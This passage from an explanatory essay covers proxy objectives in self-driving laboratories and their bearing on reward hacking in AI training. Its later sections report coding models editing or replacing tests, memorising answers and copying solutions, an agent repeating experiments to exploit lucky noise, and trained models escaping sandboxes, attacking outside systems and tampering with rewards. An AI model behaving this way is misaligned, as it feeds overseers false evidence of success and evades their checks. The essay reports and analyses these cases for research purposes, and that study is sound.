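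Adding objectives also makes the Pareto front less selective. If 100 random candidates have unrelated scores, about 5 will be on the front with two objectives, 14 with three and 28 with four. A candidate with one inflated reading can also reach the front, and someone still has to choose among the candidates on it.

### When the reward itself is uncertain

Liu and Kalinin point out that rewards in microscopy are often uncertain or probabilistic. A score calculated from a few scan lines changes from one line to the next, so they averaged each reward over five neighboring lines and used a version of hypervolume improvement that allows for noise. These methods account for variation in the score but don't test whether it is the right score to optimize.

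Liu and Kalinin also used Pareto plots to compare two measures of how closely the tip's forward and backward height profiles agree, one based on the difference in height and the other on correlation. During the search, the correlation scores clustered around a single value even though the scans ranged from good to bad, while the height-difference scores spread out smoothly. Liu and Kalinin therefore preferred the height-difference score. This is a useful test of sensitivity, but a score that responded mainly to noise could spread out just as well.

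Uncertainty about a weight is harder to average away. Suppose a team thinks that w, the value of a thousand hours of life, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5. Averaging the weighted sum over both possibilities gives the same result as setting w to 1.5, so B scores 13.5 and A scores 12.75. Yet A has an even chance of being the better catalyst. It makes more sense to keep both until the team learns which value of w is right.

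### Constraints in place of maximization

A constraint excludes candidates that fall short on some quantity, but exceeding the limit earns no extra score. In Bayesian optimization, a common method multiplies the expected improvement by the predicted chance that the recipe meets the constraint. In the earlier two-recipe example, A had an expected improvement of 0.54 and B had 0.76, so the algorithm chose B. If A has a 90% chance of surviving an hour in acid and B has a 40% chance, the products are 0.49 and 0.30, and the algorithm chooses A.

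Constraints work well when a large gain on one objective shouldn't make up for a failure on another. The earlier microscope reward only penalized harsh contact between tip and sample, whereas Liu and Kalinin tried to prevent it. They first measured where contact changed from gentle to harsh, then limited the search to settings on the gentle side.

A loop can also record a failed experiment as a broken constraint instead of a low score. Chen and colleagues recommend modeling such failures because it makes the search more robust and efficient. Snapp, Verdier and colleagues did this in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (2024), a search for 3D-printed plastic shells that absorb the most energy when crushed. When a part was too malformed to test, their software marked it as unprintable so that the algorithm would avoid similar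 designs. Only 13,250 of the 25,387 experiments produced valid data.

Selection tends to push candidates up against a constraint. If high current shortens life, the highest-current film that meets a 1,000-hour minimum will probably barely meet it. If lifetime readings scatter with a standard deviation of 100 hours, a film that reads exactly 1,000 hours has roughly an even chance of falling short. Requiring a reading of 1,165 hours would cut that chance to about 5%, but would also reject some good films.

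### Quick measurements as evidence about slower ones

A team can use a quick measurement without optimizing for it. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025) treats an experiment as a series of stages, each with its own settings and measurement. To make a solar cell, for example, a robot might deposit a film and measure its brightness, then finish the cell and measure its efficiency.

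One surrogate model predicts m from x₁, and another predicts efficiency from m and x₂. The value of a plan is

value(x₁, x₂) = E_m[EI(x₂ given m)],

which is the expected improvement in efficiency, averaged over the brightness the film might turn out to have. The robot can stop after the first stage, store the film and finish it later if it looks promising. Brightness affects which films the robot finishes, but only efficiency counts as success.

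Using brightness as evidence of efficiency is safer than maximizing it. Suppose films with brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4 make cells with efficiencies of 15%, 18%, 20% and 17%. A loop that maximizes brightness picks the last film and then tries to make brighter ones. A loop that uses brightness as evidence learns from the finished cells that the best value is about 3. An error in the proxy then wastes some experiments, but the final choice still depends on measured efficiency. This protection requires making cells from films across the brightness range, because the model can't learn that dim films make good cells if the robot never makes cells from them.

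Torresi and Friederich tested the method on artificial two-stage problems, varying the complexity of each stage, and it beat standard Bayesian optimization in all nine combinations. In a three-stage problem that hid half of each intermediate result, standard optimization did no better than random search, while the new method remained much more efficient. They also replayed four molecule searches using existing data. In three of the four, the method found a molecule in the top 1% with half the budget that standard optimization needed. One of these used calculated logP as evidence about measured solubility. These results are encouraging, but none involved new laboratory experiments.

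Multi-fidelity optimization combines cheap, rough measurements with expensive, accurate ones. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) concludes that the cheap ones help when they reveal enough about the target to justify their cost. *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) likewise bases its guidelines on how informative the cheap measurements are and how much they cost.

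An uninformative proxy measurement can harm a search. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, simulated a search with a proxy that used a fifth as much of the budget as the real measurement but was unrelated to it. The multi-fidelity method kept choosing the proxy and never caught up with ordinary Bayesian optimization. Their safeguard allows a proxy measurement only if it is expected to give enough information for the budget it uses, and if the model already has fairly low uncertainty about the experiment that an ordinary search would run next. Otherwise the loop runs that experiment.

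McDonald, Koscher and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules*, combined three tests of potency: a computer docking score with a cost set at 0.01, a laboratory test at one concentration at 0.2, and a full IC50 measurement at 1. On published data, the combination did best when the lower-cost tests were moderately informative. Running the lower-cost tests on every molecule and advancing the top candidates worked better when those tests were very informative, while going straight to the full measurement worked better when they were only slightly informative.

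The team then used the method to search for inhibitors of an enzyme that helps regulate genes. In the second round, the algorithm selected the molecule with the best docking score from the first round for laboratory testing, where it inhibited the enzyme by only 11%. A search that maximized docking scores would have ranked that molecule first, but this search spent one inexpensive test on it. Docking's share of the budget fell from 39% in the first round to 4% in the second. The search found several inhibitors with an IC50 below 1 micromolar. It still optimized for potency, so only the team's limits on lipophilicity and toxicity when generating the molecules guarded against molecular obesity.

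Researchers can use past records to judge which quick measurements to trust. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and D'Amour, 2023) combined short-term measures from an online recommendation system into a proxy for a slower measure, using experiments that recorded both. A laboratory could do the same with past records of early current and lifetime. But the method relies on new experiments resembling the old ones, and an optimizer often looks for recipes unlike those already tested.

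### Repeating the winner and stopping early

In the search for energy-absorbing shells, one design absorbed 75.2% of the theoretical maximum in a single test, the highest reading of the campaign. When Snapp and colleagues repeated the test, the design averaged 73.1%, and other designs had higher averages, including one that averaged 73.3% over 15 copies. These averages still exceeded the previous record of 71.8%, for balsa wood, but the paper's abstract gives the single reading of 75.2%.

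A model can reduce this problem before anyone repeats a test. In noisy simulations, Torresi and Friederich found that choosing the candidate with the best predicted average gave better results than choosing the one with the best single reading. Like shrinkage, this method corrects for random error in the readings but not for a faulty measure.

A confirmation test can detect a faulty proxy because it measures something different and closer to the goal. It should include some early and low-scoring candidates for comparison. If the team sends the best film from each round for a slow test, it can also stop when the slow-test results stop improving. In the hydrogen campaign, where the last round's film did worst after 1,000 hours, the team would go back to a film from the second or third round.

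Many loops stop when their own score levels off, as Liu and Kalinin's does when hypervolume stops growing. This saves time but does not detect a Goodhart effect, because the score can keep rising long after performance on the actual goal has started to fall.

If the team uses confirmation readings to pick a winner, the optimizer's curse applies to those readings too, so the team should test the winner once more before reporting a figure.

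### People who watch and revise the objective

The largest improvements in the shell campaign often followed human changes. The score measured how much energy a shell absorbed before the stress on it exceeded a limit:

efficiency = (1/σ_t) ∫ σ dε.

Here σ is the stress, ε is the fraction by which the shell has shortened, and σ_t is the stress limit. The integral runs until the stress first exceeds that limit. For about the first 4,800 experiments, the algorithm used the same limit for every shell. The researchers noticed that shells could score badly for several reasons. They switched to scoring each shell by its highest efficiency at any limit, and also recorded that limit. The best result soon rose from 45% to 55%.

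The team later noticed that many plastic parts had the right mass but failed a height check. The robot had been removing the parts while the printer bed was still hot, which bent them. After the team let the bed cool first, the best result rose from 60% to 68%. The handling had made good designs look bad, and the team discovered this through the height check, which was not part of the objective. Because there was no second campaign with everything left unchanged, it is unclear how much of either gain came from the intervention.

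Snapp and Brown (2023), in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, turned this experience into advice. They recommend watching four plots during a campaign:

- the score against each setting, to see whether the best results are at the edge of the allowed range
- predicted scores against measured ones
- the distance between each new experiment and earlier ones
- the full range of results, with the score plotted against a second quantity that the loop isn't optimizing

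The last plot is Snapp and Brown's main check on the choice of objective. They suggest a second quantity that is related to the score but not directly connected to it, such as stiffness in a search for toughness. The other plots mostly show how well the search is working, and a model can predict even a useless proxy very accurately. When the best results are at the edge of the range, Snapp and Brown advise widening it if possible. A team should run a confirmation test first, because a wider range includes conditions where the proxy hasn't been tested.

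*The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* reports that human-guided campaigns use samples more efficiently in exploratory work, where objectives and constraints change along the way. It describes planners that pause for human approval at set points. *AI4X Roadmap*, a research agenda from 2025, proposes rewards that cover several time scales and that people could amend as they learn more. It also predicts that a community of "reward function engineers" will emerge.

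Revising the objective is risky because people may change it to suit the results they already have. Recording each change and its reason would make this easier to spot. Keeping raw data also helps. Snapp and colleagues had the full stress curves, so they could calculate the new score for shells they had already crushed.

### Whether adding the missing objective is enough

Adding the missing objective solves the problem only if the team knows what is missing, can measure it within the loop and measures it soundly. Each condition can fail. The team searching for light-resistant molecules discovered only after its search that the solvent was limiting the molecules' lifetimes. Teams that know they need a durable catalyst may be unable to wait 1,000 hours for each result, so they add a quicker proxy, such as mixing entropy. The manganese–titanium oxide had a good stability score because it was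 dissolving. Ada's optimization of palladium films met all three conditions for the trade-off the team cared about, so adding the objective worked well there.

Teams also have good reason to keep the objective simple and spend the savings on a better final test. Suppose a quick test has errors as large as the real differences between films, as in the earlier bell-curve model with s = 1. A slow test has no error but costs 20 times as much, and the budget covers 200 quick tests or the equivalent.

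| Plan | Quick tests | Slow tests | True value of the chosen film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tests of random films | 0 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Quick tests only | 200 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Quick tests, then slow tests of the top five | 100 | 5 | 2.3 |

The combined plan performs much better than the alternatives, without using weights or a Pareto front. But, as with the catalyst shortlists, it works only if the quick score hasn't already excluded all the good films.

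Published comparisons between single scores and Pareto searches reach different conclusions. Haddadnia and colleagues simulated a common carbon-coupling reaction with targets for yield, cost and temperature. Within 50 experiments, a search using their ranked score found conditions that met all three targets, while a Pareto search didn't. But in *Bayesian Optimization for Molecules Should Be Pareto-Aware*, Yong, Hosseini-Gerami and colleagues (2025) found that a Pareto search beat a fixed weighted sum on three molecular design tasks in speed, chemical diversity and coverage of the Pareto front. Part of the difference comes from how the studies measured success. The first tested whether a search met preset targets, which favors a score built around them, while the second's measures included coverage of the front, which favors a Pareto search. A team that already knows its requirements should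 probably use the ranked score, and one that will choose later should search for the front.

Neither comparison tested whether the measured quantities matched a more distant goal. To test that, the team needs a check that is not part of the objective, as the table shows.

| Remedy | Random noise | Missing quantity or trade-off | Artifact that depends on the recipe | Test conditions unlike those of use |
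|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted or ranked score | No | Yes, if the added measure and the weights or thresholds are sound | No | No |
| Pareto-front search | No | Yes, if the added measure is sound | Only if another objective exposes it | No |
| Constraint | No | Yes, if the team knows how much is enough | Only if the team can exclude the recipes that cause it | No |
| Quick test as evidence about a slower one | Partly | Yes, if the slower test captures the quantity | Yes, if the slower test doesn't share it | Yes, if the slower test uses realistic conditions |
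| Repeats and shrinkage | Yes | No | No | No |
| Confirmation test and early stopping | Yes, if independent of the selection | Detects it, if the test captures the quantity | Detects it, if the test works differently | Detects it, if the test uses realistic conditions |
| Human revision of the objective | Little | Yes, if someone notices | Yes, if a second measurement reveals it | Yes, if the team can change the test |

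## Language models that choose experiments and write objectives

In most of the campaigns described so far, people wrote the objective and a statistical program maximized it. The program received only settings and scores, so it couldn't tell a bad recipe from a bad measurement. A language model can also read a description of the aim, published papers and the instrument's records. It might notice a faulty score, as the researchers did when they found that a hot printer bed was bending their plastic shells. It can also write the objective, though in the protein-synthesis campaign GPT-5 designed recipes to lower a fixed one, cost per gram.

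In *La Agente Óptima*, Müller, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that chooses experiments and writes objectives. A language model turns a plain-language request into a program that runs Bayesian optimization, which chooses most of the experiments. The language model handles anything that later needs interpretation and can also propose an experiment directly.

### A failed measurement recorded as 180°

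In one test, the agent controlled a robot that mixes liquids and photographs a droplet of each mixture on a surface. The contact angle is the angle at which the droplet's edge meets the surface, and it is smaller when the liquid spreads more. The team asked the agent for a mixture of ethanol and the detergent sodium dodecyl sulfate (SDS) with a contact angle of 65° ± 1°.

The agent's program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, the angle of a droplet that doesn't spread at all. The target was 65°, so each failure counted as a miss of 115°, while the best of the agent's starting recipes measured 71.4° and missed by only 6.4°. One such failure entry can make the surrogate model predict poor results for similar recipes.

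Three experiments failed. The first called for 60% ethanol, but the robot's stock solutions could reach only about 50%. The algorithm's next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. With the operator's approval, the agent lowered the limit to 50% and restarted the search with the valid data, but it left the 180° rule in place. The other two failures came at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results so far. The experimenter found that a backlight had shifted slightly, which stopped the software from tracing the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent about the backlight, and the program entered 180° for both experiments.

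When the agent reviewed the results, it recognized that a failed measurement is missing data, not a bad result. It proposed a new campaign that reused all 18 valid observations. The new program would retry a failed measurement up to twice and record no value if it still failed. Five more experiments ran without a failure, and the best angle was 68.1°. The operator then allowed one last experiment. The agent combined the highest possible ethanol content with the best SDS level so far and got 67.8°, still 1.8° outside the accepted range. It concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach 65° and recommended repeat measurements and a different formulation.

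A person found the shifted backlight, and the agent corrected a recording rule that its own program had introduced. The paper's abstract is less precise, crediting the agent with having "identified and corrected a mid-run measurement failure". It is unclear how much the correction helped, because no parallel campaign kept the old rule. The false values drove the search away from good recipes rather than toward bad ones, so the error wasn't a Goodhart effect. Conventional software can avoid the same mistake by marking failures separately, as the shell campaign did.

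### A green score with no measurement in it

In another test, the agent ran a flow reactor that uses light and a catalyst to attach a trifluoromethyl group (one carbon and three fluorine atoms) to a molecule. The operator asked for a high yield and greener conditions but didn't define "greener". The agent wrote a "green score" with a maximum of 100 and penalties for four things:

- the amount of catalyst
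- the amount of trifluoroacetic anhydride, which supplies the trifluoromethyl group
- the amount of oxidant
- the dose of light, based on its intensity and the time the mixture spends in the reactor

Müller and colleagues note that this score closely resembles one that operators had designed for unrelated campaigns on the same type of platform. The resemblance suggests that the score is sensible, though both could have the same omissions. None of the four penalties covers solvent, purification or starting material that does not become product.

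The software calculates the green score from the settings alone, so noise and instrument artifacts can't affect it. For the same reason, it doesn't depend on whether the reaction works. Conditions that scored a perfect 100 gave a yield of only 15.2%, and a search for the green score alone could have stopped there. The agent avoided this by keeping yield as a separate objective and searching for a Pareto front. After 20 experiments, the highest yield was 48.5%, with a green score of 82.5.

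The operator then asked the agent to optimize yield alone. The agent reused the existing data, and its next experiment reached a yield of 58.8%, while the green score fell to 74.4. This was not a Goodhart effect, because the operator had changed the goal, but it shows how quickly a quantity can decline once the objective no longer includes it.

A human-directed campaign on the same reaction reached 70.9% after 50 experiments, and 63.9% when Müller and colleagues compared it with the agent's campaign at equal spending on consumables. The agent stopped after 23 experiments. Its campaign cost 13% less overall, including about $110 in language-model fees, and its best conditions turned a larger share of the reactants' mass into product. That share wasn't in the objective, but it is only a partial check on the green score because using less reagent improves both.

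The agent also chose a proxy in an entirely computational search. It was looking for molecules whose lowest excited states of two different types are in the reverse of the usual energy order, which makes the gap between them negative. After a trial calculation ran too slowly, the agent switched to a faster method. Müller and colleagues later compared its results with published values they had hidden from the agent. The faster method ranked the molecules well but did not reproduce the negative gaps, and the best molecule in the search had a calculated gap of +0.223 electronvolts. The ranking was still a good guide, although a team that relied on the calculated values might have given up.

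### What the model can see

An agent can catch only the errors that show up in the records it receives. The first flow experiment reported a yield of exactly zero, which could have meant a failed reaction or a failed measurement. When the operator asked the agent to investigate, it retrieved the raw NMR spectrum and found a strong signal elsewhere but no peak where the product should appear, which supported the reported yield. In the contact-angle campaign, by contrast, the agent saw the backlight fault only as a missing value.

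*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, by Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, describes a similar blind spot. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to find mixtures that produce hydrogen under light, choosing from 25 ingredients. A robot tested its recipes in batches of 16. In the first 20 batches, the best mixtures made so much hydrogen that they saturated the detector, so their readings were too low. Saturation hides differences among the best recipes, which matter most to the search. The researchers could see the problem because the peaks in the detector's output had split in two, but the model received only the area of each peak. The researchers shortened the illumination from 60 minutes to 15, and the model spent three batches retesting its leading recipes.

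The model also made mistakes with information it did have. It counted the whole weight of a platinum salt as platinum, although platinum makes up only about 40% of it. After batch 15, it described a "relatively flat optimum plateau" around its best recipe, although halving the SDS had cut hydrogen output by almost half, and it didn't correct this until batch 19. In a later run, it reverted to the recipe that had worked best with 60 minutes of light and used too little platinum in the remaining batches. The researchers attribute that lapse to the model's limited memory and a failed data-analysis tool. The loop kept running through all of these errors, and people found them by inspecting the logs.

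Access to the literature could help or mislead the model. The researchers gave it 20 fresh starts without their reference files. In half of them, it found a paper reporting that SDS harms a similar system, and only four of the 20 opening batches included SDS. With the reference files, 14 of 20 opening batches included it. The model's best recipes and the chemists' best recipes all contained SDS.

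Human chemists and the model each designed 160 further experiments from the same starting data. The model searched more narrowly. When the researchers restarted it 20 times from that data, 194 of its 320 proposals used the same four ingredients, and only two used the four in the chemists' eventual best recipe. The chemists tried 88 distinct recipes, while the model tried 75 and 64 in two of its runs. Part of that difference arose because the researchers had prompted the model to repeat experiments to check for noise.

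The researchers then remade each side's best recipe 15 times. The chemists' recipe averaged 126 micromoles of hydrogen an hour, and the model's averaged 117 and 103 in two versions of its campaign. The gap between 126 and 117 is about 1.9 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but the gap between 126 and 103 is much too large to be. The chemists put about 35 person-hours of thought into their result. Batches of 16 may also have put the model at a disadvantage. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that searches run by a model alone worked best when it chose one experiment at a time.

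The comparison measured how well each side raised the proxy. As in the mobile robot's search, a short test with a sacrificial reagent doesn't show which recipe would last longer.

### Whether a model learns from the results

A model might also ignore the results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested this with an agent that chose which genes to switch off in human cells, looking for genes with a large effect. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and the researchers looked up the outcomes in stored data instead of running new experiments. In a second version, they shuffled the outcomes so the agent received real values attached to the wrong genes.

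With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found an average of 265 hits across five datasets when the feedback was true and 270 when it was shuffled, compared with 152 for random choice. The model's prior knowledge of genes was useful, but the feedback made no difference. Two smaller models also did no worse with shuffled feedback. An agent like this couldn't exploit an instrument artifact or learn from a better measurement, because both require following the readings.

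A newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, did learn from results. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed red, yellow and blue food coloring with water to match a target, and an instrument measured how much light each mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The prompt called the inputs x and the outputs y and never mentioned color, so the model had to rely on feedback. The table compares the model with Bayesian optimization over 48 mixtures per campaign. Errors are in thousandths of a unit of absorbance.

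| Target | Mixtures needed, Bayesian | Mixtures needed, Opus 5 | Lowest error, Bayesian | Lowest error, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 3 | Never matched | 11 | 29.2 | 10.0 |

Opus 5 matched every target sooner than the Bayesian program, though it finished target 2 with twice the error. Each method ran only one campaign per target, and the Bayesian program started with 12 random recipes, while Opus 5 started with five planned ones. The results are therefore stronger evidence that Opus 5 used feedback than that it is the better optimizer.

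The three wavelengths were also an incomplete proxy for color. On target 2, the two methods' best mixtures had similar readings but looked different, so at least one was the wrong color. The instrument took readings at 400, 600 and 700 nanometers, but red food dyes absorb mostly between 400 and 600. During that campaign, Opus 5 concluded that the first input, the red dye, was unimportant. If the prompt had mentioned color, the model might have questioned the choice of wavelengths, which a Gaussian process can't do.

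### Repeating a mixture for a lucky reading

Opus 5 began to repeat nearly identical mixtures once it judged that only noise separated its best ones from the target. Qin and colleagues report that it did this to get a better score from "favorable noise draws". For target 3, it also ran simulations to find the best way to get a lucky reading.

This amounts to deliberately exploiting the optimizer's curse. If the score is the lowest error in any single reading, repeating a mixture can improve the score without improving the mixture. The tactic achieved little here. On target 3, it failed to lower the error. On target 1, the best reading came in the 20th experiment, just after the model had decided to repeat a mixture, so it may have been lucky. The 28 further attempts didn't beat it.

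The mechanism is ordinary selection on noise, which a Gaussian process can also produce by repeatedly testing similar recipes. Opus 5, however, worked out how its score could improve without a better match and planned experiments accordingly. Opus 5 is closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category than a metal film is, but nothing suggests that it had a goal beyond its score. A simple remedy is to have the agent name one final mixture, then score that mixture on fresh measurements.

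None of these studies describes an agent that falsified a reading. The color-matching agent had little opportunity to do so, because it could propose mixtures and analyze data, but separate software recorded the measurements. Óptima's language model wrote the program that passed results to the optimizer, which is how the false 180° values reached it. Keeping that step outside the agent's control would guard against both honest mistakes and deliberate falsification.

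Outsiders also need the records to spot such behavior. Qin and colleagues could describe the search for lucky readings because they had saved the model's reasons for each choice. Ding and colleagues reviewed 24 automated research systems, most of them purely computational, and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

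Repeating results outside the loop checks them without relying on the model's stated reasons. R&D World reports that an automated system, Maria, ran 10,080 reactions, using prompts that scientists had written, to improve a method of joining carbon to nitrogen. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated representative reactions by hand at a larger scale. Yields improved for 11 of 14 pairs of starting materials and more than doubled for eight.

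## What laboratory proxy failures show about reward hacking in AI training

When Opus 5 repeated a mixture hoping for a lucky reading, the score affected only which mixture it tried next, whereas in training a score changes the model itself. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and each attempt gets a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats.

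For a coding task, the reward may be 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. There is no such check for whether an answer is helpful, so developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Both rewards are proxies. Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high reward without doing what developers meant the reward to encourage.

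Reward hacking can happen without any sign of cunning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the advocacy group MIRI, retells OpenAI's explanation of why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model intended to encourage a "Nerdy" persona gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models. As with the ingredient that made films spread past the edge of their discs, the score contained a repeatable error, and the search moved toward results that the error favored.

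### Scores that rise while quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this kind of divergence in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model, the proxy, and tracked the "gold" score that the large model gave its answers.

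They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the model's answers from the original ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

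With d = √KL, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The second formula breaks down near d = 0.

In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it reaches its peak of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 raises d to 3.16 and lowers the gold score to 0.66. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

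Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. The paper connects these results to the four kinds of Goodhart effect. If the proxy were the gold score plus bell-curve noise, the gold score would keep rising, as the winning film's true value did in the earlier model, so the paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because that was true of the answers it was trained on. Extremal effects are a plausible explanation for the curves, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

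*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization in those methods and may have made it worse.

The 2022 experiment measured a divergence between the proxy's score and the judge's score. It tracked both throughout the search, which few laboratory campaigns have done. However, as in the EGFR potency experiment, the judge was a model similar in design to the proxy, so the two could share errors that people would notice.

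### Why more optimization can reverse a gain

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small artificial environments in which they could calculate the true reward exactly. They drew a true reward and an unrelated one at random, and made proxies by blending the two in varying proportions. They measured harm as the gap between the highest true reward reached at any level of optimization and the true reward at full optimization. The gap was above zero in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real training, but it shows that optimizing a mismatched proxy fully often doesn't reduce the true reward below its peak.

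They explain the reversal geometrically. Each way of behaving in such an environment corresponds to a point in a shape with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in which the optimizer tries to move. Suppose an answer has accuracy x and polish y, neither of which can be negative, and limited effort keeps 2x + y from exceeding 3. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y. Starting from zero, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase both equally, until the optimizer reaches the limit at x = 1 and y = 1. It can still raise the proxy by moving along the edge, giving up one unit of accuracy for two of polish, until it reaches x = 0 and y = 3. The proxy rises from 0 to 2 to 3, while the true reward goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

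This is another form of the trade-off between a catalyst's rate and its lifetime. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the reversal, but it requires a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

### Coding models that game their tests

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports later evidence from its tests of OpenAI's widely used o3 model. It hacked its score in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. In another set, where it could see the scoring code, it hacked its score in every run of one task. In one case it replaced the function that graded its programs with one that always reported success.

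*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made such behavior easier to count. It altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, if the correct output was 4, a test might require 5. Models were told to follow the written task and not to modify the tests, so any pass was a violation. With one expected value changed per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which are short puzzles. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

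The rates depended heavily on the set-up. The table gives GPT-5's results on tasks with two contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Software projects | 54% | 9% |

These figures show that the same model can appear almost perfectly honest or almost entirely dishonest depending on a paragraph of instructions. They don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary work, because impossible tasks are unusual.

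Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used solvable tasks. Coding agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system, and could run a visible set of tests as they worked. A hidden set then tested the same features in combination. The score for reward hacking was

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was still 43–48 percentage points under each of three search strategies for choosing which drafts to improve. Gaps at the upper end of the range grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the software, and more search didn't reliably shrink them. Instead of writing a working compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorized answers.

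SpecBench is the closest of these studies to a laboratory campaign, and its hidden tests serve as the confirmation test. But the gap between visible and hidden test scores also includes failures that involve no cheating. A program whose features work separately but not together may just be badly written, much as a catalyst can be active but fragile. This could explain why weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, while ImpossibleBench generally found more cheating by stronger models, except for Anthropic's.

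Cheating can also inflate a score by less than its frequency suggests. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that one Claude model copied 63% of its successful fixes on a benchmark from existing solutions. After Cursor blocked access to the solutions, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. This drop was only 14 points, although the model had copied fixes for about 55% of all the tasks, so it could apparently solve most of the tasks it had copied fixes for.

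### Gaming that spreads to other behavior

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. For the study, MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through extra training documents, then trained them on coding tasks where the hacks worked. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack sharply increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

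In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The tasks had three loopholes, one of which let a program exit with a success code before any test ran. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most runs. When the models learned about the loopholes only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, two of the four learned to hack.

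The spread to other behavior was uneven. In the worst run with synthetic documents alone, the rate of misaligned answers averaged 12.8% across the tests and reached 65% on a test of willingness to frame a colleague. On other tests in the same run, it was 5.5% or lower. Two of the four models had also become more misaligned after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't explain all of the change. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, hacking was harder to produce than the research group expected, and Qwen 3 models that hacked one coding problem tended not to hack others.

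Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger test, in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments (tasks with their scoring systems) that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The model did not behave this way to the same degree before the training, which makes it much more likely that the training was responsible. In tests without a clear grader, however, the hacking model appeared aligned.

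The same document reports problems in ordinary training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. During a month-long freeze that began in April, the company flagged over 10% of its training environments for hackable rewards, broken tasks and other faults.

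These reports followed real incidents in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests, and Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies pointed to their training environments as a source of the problem. The evidence for that link is still incomplete. Anthropic later assessed its own incidents and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning involved, and found that its rate had not risen during training.

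### The argument from the laboratory

The argument that laboratory failures tell us something about AI training has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated experiments and AI training both select on an imperfect measure of what people want.
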